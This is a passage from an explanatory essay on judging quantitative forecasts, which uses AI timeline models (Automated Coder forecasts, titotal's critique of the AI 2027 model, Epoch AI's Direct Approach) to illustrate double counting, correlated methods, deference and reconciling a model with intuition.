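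The mid-2026 update added two other ways to carry out the second step. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until the uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

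The present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high. The same calculation gives 33 months if the uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4, so although the formula is simple and anyone can check it, uncertainty about this one input changes the result by 20 months.

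The update also clarified that the dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, such as one imposed by governments. The earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Anyone who wants to predict when an Automated Coder will actually arrive still has to judge how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

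### From the model's date to the forecaster's date

In December 2025, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder with Eli Lifland's inputs, but his final forecast was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project published his reasons for the difference, so readers can check them for double counting.

His main reason was that the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found. The project's previous model had dated a similar milestone to December 2028, while Lifland's own forecast was 2030, which he now thinks was closer. But the team has since found some of the mistakes that made the old model's dates too early, and the new model corrects them. Making the full adjustment again would count those mistakes twice. Lifland recognised this and said he was allowing less for unknown errors this time. His total adjustment is still about a year and a half, but part of it now has a different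 cause.

That other cause is a possible shortage of training data. The model has no separate input for data and assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland can therefore reasonably adjust for a worsening shortage, but not for the data limits that AI companies have already had to work around, because any delay those caused is already part of the time-horizon trend.

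It is also unclear why unknown mistakes should make the date later. Lifland's evidence that they do is his experience with one earlier model. For the period after the Automated Coder, he instead adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. That adjustment has a clearer basis because he identifies a specific omission and the direction of its effect.

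Kokotajlo mostly followed the model over his intuition. He felt that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, citing how much coding agents had improved in the past year. The time-horizon trend measures much the same improvement, so adjusting fully for it would have counted it twice. He also had private information that suggested earlier dates, but generally wanted to be cautious, which favored later ones. He left the median where it was and widened the range on both sides. This is sensible when a forecaster doubts a model but can't tell in which direction it is wrong, although it leaves the private information out of the median until he can judge how far to move it.

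A third forecaster joined them for the 2026 update and made the cuts described earlier, from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035. Both changes fit a 20% chance that the model is useless, with fallback estimates of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

The forecaster did not give these numbers, but working them out shows what someone would have to believe for the adjustment to be right. A reader who thinks the fallback estimates are too low can then object to them directly.

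This forecaster also checked whether the model already accounted for one possible reason to expect a later date. Poor judgment and unreliable behaviour in AI systems might delay the Automated Coder. But these problems already limit how much the systems help programmers today, so the uplift trend includes their effect. They justify a later date only if judgment and reliability improve more slowly than other skills.

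The forecaster may have counted another piece of evidence twice. Early results from an outside evaluation suggested that the latest AI systems had about as much research taste as human experts. The forecaster cited this as a reason to expect the Automated Coder earlier than the model's forecast, but the same research had also influenced the model's values for research taste. Those values mainly affect what happens after the Automated Coder arrives, so the overlap is probably small.

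### When three methods agree

The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had chosen the inputs without working out the results in his head, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. He noted that a fourth method also agreed. It put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 if progress continued at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%.

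This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person guessed the inputs to all three methods. Someone who expects fast progress may choose a high present uplift, fast revenue growth and a short required horizon, even without looking at any results. The methods also share most of the model. They differ in how they estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, but they use the same projections of when that much will exist. If those projections are too fast, all three dates will be too early. The fourth method compares progress with a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, using some of the same measures, including uplift.

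Suppose each method has a typical error of 2 years and the correlation between any two errors is r. The typical error of their average is:

2 × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

If the errors are unrelated, this is 1.15 years, so three methods are much better than one. If their correlation is 0.8, it is 1.86 years, and the second and third methods hardly help. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be low when one person supplies the guesses.

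The forecasters accept that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, just as a researcher should settle a regression's design before running it on the current bill, but Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. A stronger check would be for people with different expectations to set the inputs for each method separately.

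Deference to other researchers creates a further overlap. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because he respected the views of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In the simplified calculation, this moves the Automated Coder from 15 months away to 21.

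Deferring to knowledgeable colleagues may well have improved Kokotajlo's forecast, but someone who later averages his estimate with Lifland's will count Lifland's opinion twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kokotajlo would have said 3.5 months alone, Lifland says 6.5, and Kokotajlo moves halfway to 5. The average of the two published estimates is 5.75, which gives Lifland three-quarters of the weight, while the average of their original estimates is 5. Forecasters who work together can prevent this by publishing their estimates from before they deferred along with their final ones.

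Kokotajlo and Lifland have used the same model and discussed the same evidence, but even with deference, the gap between their forecasts has stayed about the same. Lifland calls this somewhat concerning. The two disagree mainly about inputs that data cannot yet settle.

### A critique of the *AI 2027* model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the code behind the timeline in *AI 2027*. The scenario's authors had given about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

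4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Even an AI system limited to nanosecond-long tasks would reach every possible threshold before the end of 2029. The original model treated the speed-up of 10% per doubling as certain, although it had a large effect on the forecast. The other main curve, labelled exponential, also accelerated because the model added a separate speed-up from AI research assistance.

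The critique also ran the model backwards. The model implied that help from AI systems made AI progress 66% faster at the start of 2025 than in 2022, but one of its developers had estimated a speed-up of 3% to 30%. Running a model backwards is a useful test for any model of a trend, because we know more about the past than the future.

Another part of the model included a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation did not use it. The simulation used dates that each forecaster had set by judgment, which differed considerably from the curve's. A reader could easily have taken the fit as evidence for the final forecast. To show how little the time-horizon data narrowed the forecast, titotal drew six defensible fits to it. Under these curves, superhuman coding would arrive in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never.

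Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted several errors, dropped one argument for accelerating growth and paid titotal a $500 reward. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical runs. But they defended using guesses, because there were no data on some of the most important factors. Leaving out such a factor is also a guess, because it assumes the factor has no effect. They also thought their model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see where their dates came from.

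Later revisions supported titotal on one important point. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, and the AI Futures Project attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. The old model did not account for research getting harder as easy discoveries run out, and it contained a bug that exaggerated how much future AI systems would speed up research before they could fully automate coding. When corrections to the method can move a forecast by several years, simulations that vary only the inputs will give too narrow a range.

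Progress at roughly three-quarters of the scenario's pace is still much closer to the forecast than most critics would have expected given the model's shaky foundations. A reader of the exchange suggested one explanation, which was to treat the forecast as the intuition of well-informed people who had found curves to match it. That would still be evidence, but of a different kind from a straightforward extrapolation. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the inputs somewhat towards his existing beliefs, and that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

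A researcher who already gives weight to Lifland's and Kokotajlo's judgment should not count their model as separate evidence, because it is built on that same judgment. The model can still correct their intuitions, as it did when its results led Kokotajlo to move his forecast to a later date. It should get some weight of its own when its results surprise them.

Titotal concluded that people should not base major decisions on such models and should instead prefer plans that work under great uncertainty. One defender of *AI 2027* answered that carrying on as normal also depends on a forecast, usually an unstated one that little will change. In government policy, there may be no plan that suits both fast and slow progress, so even rough evidence about the odds can be useful. This is a good argument for forecasting with flawed models, but it does not make them more accurate, so anyone who acts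 on one should use the wider range that its flaws justify.

### When a model contradicts the people who supplied its inputs

Most disagreements between a model and a forecaster could arise because they use different inputs. An exercise by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute largely ruled this out by putting the 2022 tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The model uses the relationship between computing power and AI performance to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. It then projects when someone will be able to afford that much, given growth in spending and improvements in algorithms.

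| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own chance by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

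The tournament's forecasters expected much slower growth than Epoch AI did, which made the model's median date 16 to 29 years later. Even so, the model's probability by 2070 was 14 times the superforecasters' own estimate and four times the experts'.

The superforecasters' inputs may have been too cautious. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run in 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was $60 million. Epoch AI could use research that appeared after the tournament closed in October 2022. Better inputs would have widened the disagreement, because faster growth makes the model give an earlier date.

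The forecasters could still have been consistent. They might have rejected Epoch AI's figures, which the model still used for everything the tournament had not asked about, including how much computing power transformative AI would need. They might also have been answering a different question, because in their own forecasts, transformative AI meant a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. A forecaster could believe that companies will be able to train a very capable system by 2070 and still doubt that the economy will grow that fast.

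A calculation shows how much they would have to doubt the model. Suppose a superforecaster thinks transformative AI can arrive by 2070 only if the model is right. Their 3.75% forecast must then equal the model's 53% multiplied by the chance that the model is right, so that chance is about 7%. If transformative AI could also arrive another way, the chance must be lower still. The same calculation gives 25% for the experts.

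These levels of doubt may be reasonable. If a superforecaster gives a 40% chance that the model's amount of computing power is enough, and a 25% chance that such a system would then produce 15% growth, the result is 53% × 0.40 × 0.25 = 5.3%, not far from their own answer. But someone who puts both chances at 70% should arrive at 26%, and would have to reconcile that with an answer near 5%.

When a model contradicts the person who supplied its inputs, averaging the two numbers is the wrong first response. For the superforecasters it would give 28%, without showing whether the error lies in an input, the model or their overall judgment. A better response is to:

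1. Check that the model and the forecaster are answering the same question.
2. List the assumptions that the forecaster did not supply, and give each a probability.
3. Calculate the forecast that these probabilities imply, and compare it with the original intuition.
4. If they still disagree, decide which number is least believable, and change that one.

The researcher can do the same with the bill. Suppose the regression gives 30% even after the researcher adds their own rating of the party leaders' support, and they still believe 60%. If they think the regression underestimates how much such support helps a bill pass, they can check how often earlier bills with that much support passed. If those bills passed about as often as the regression predicts, the researcher no longer has the main reason for going above 30%.
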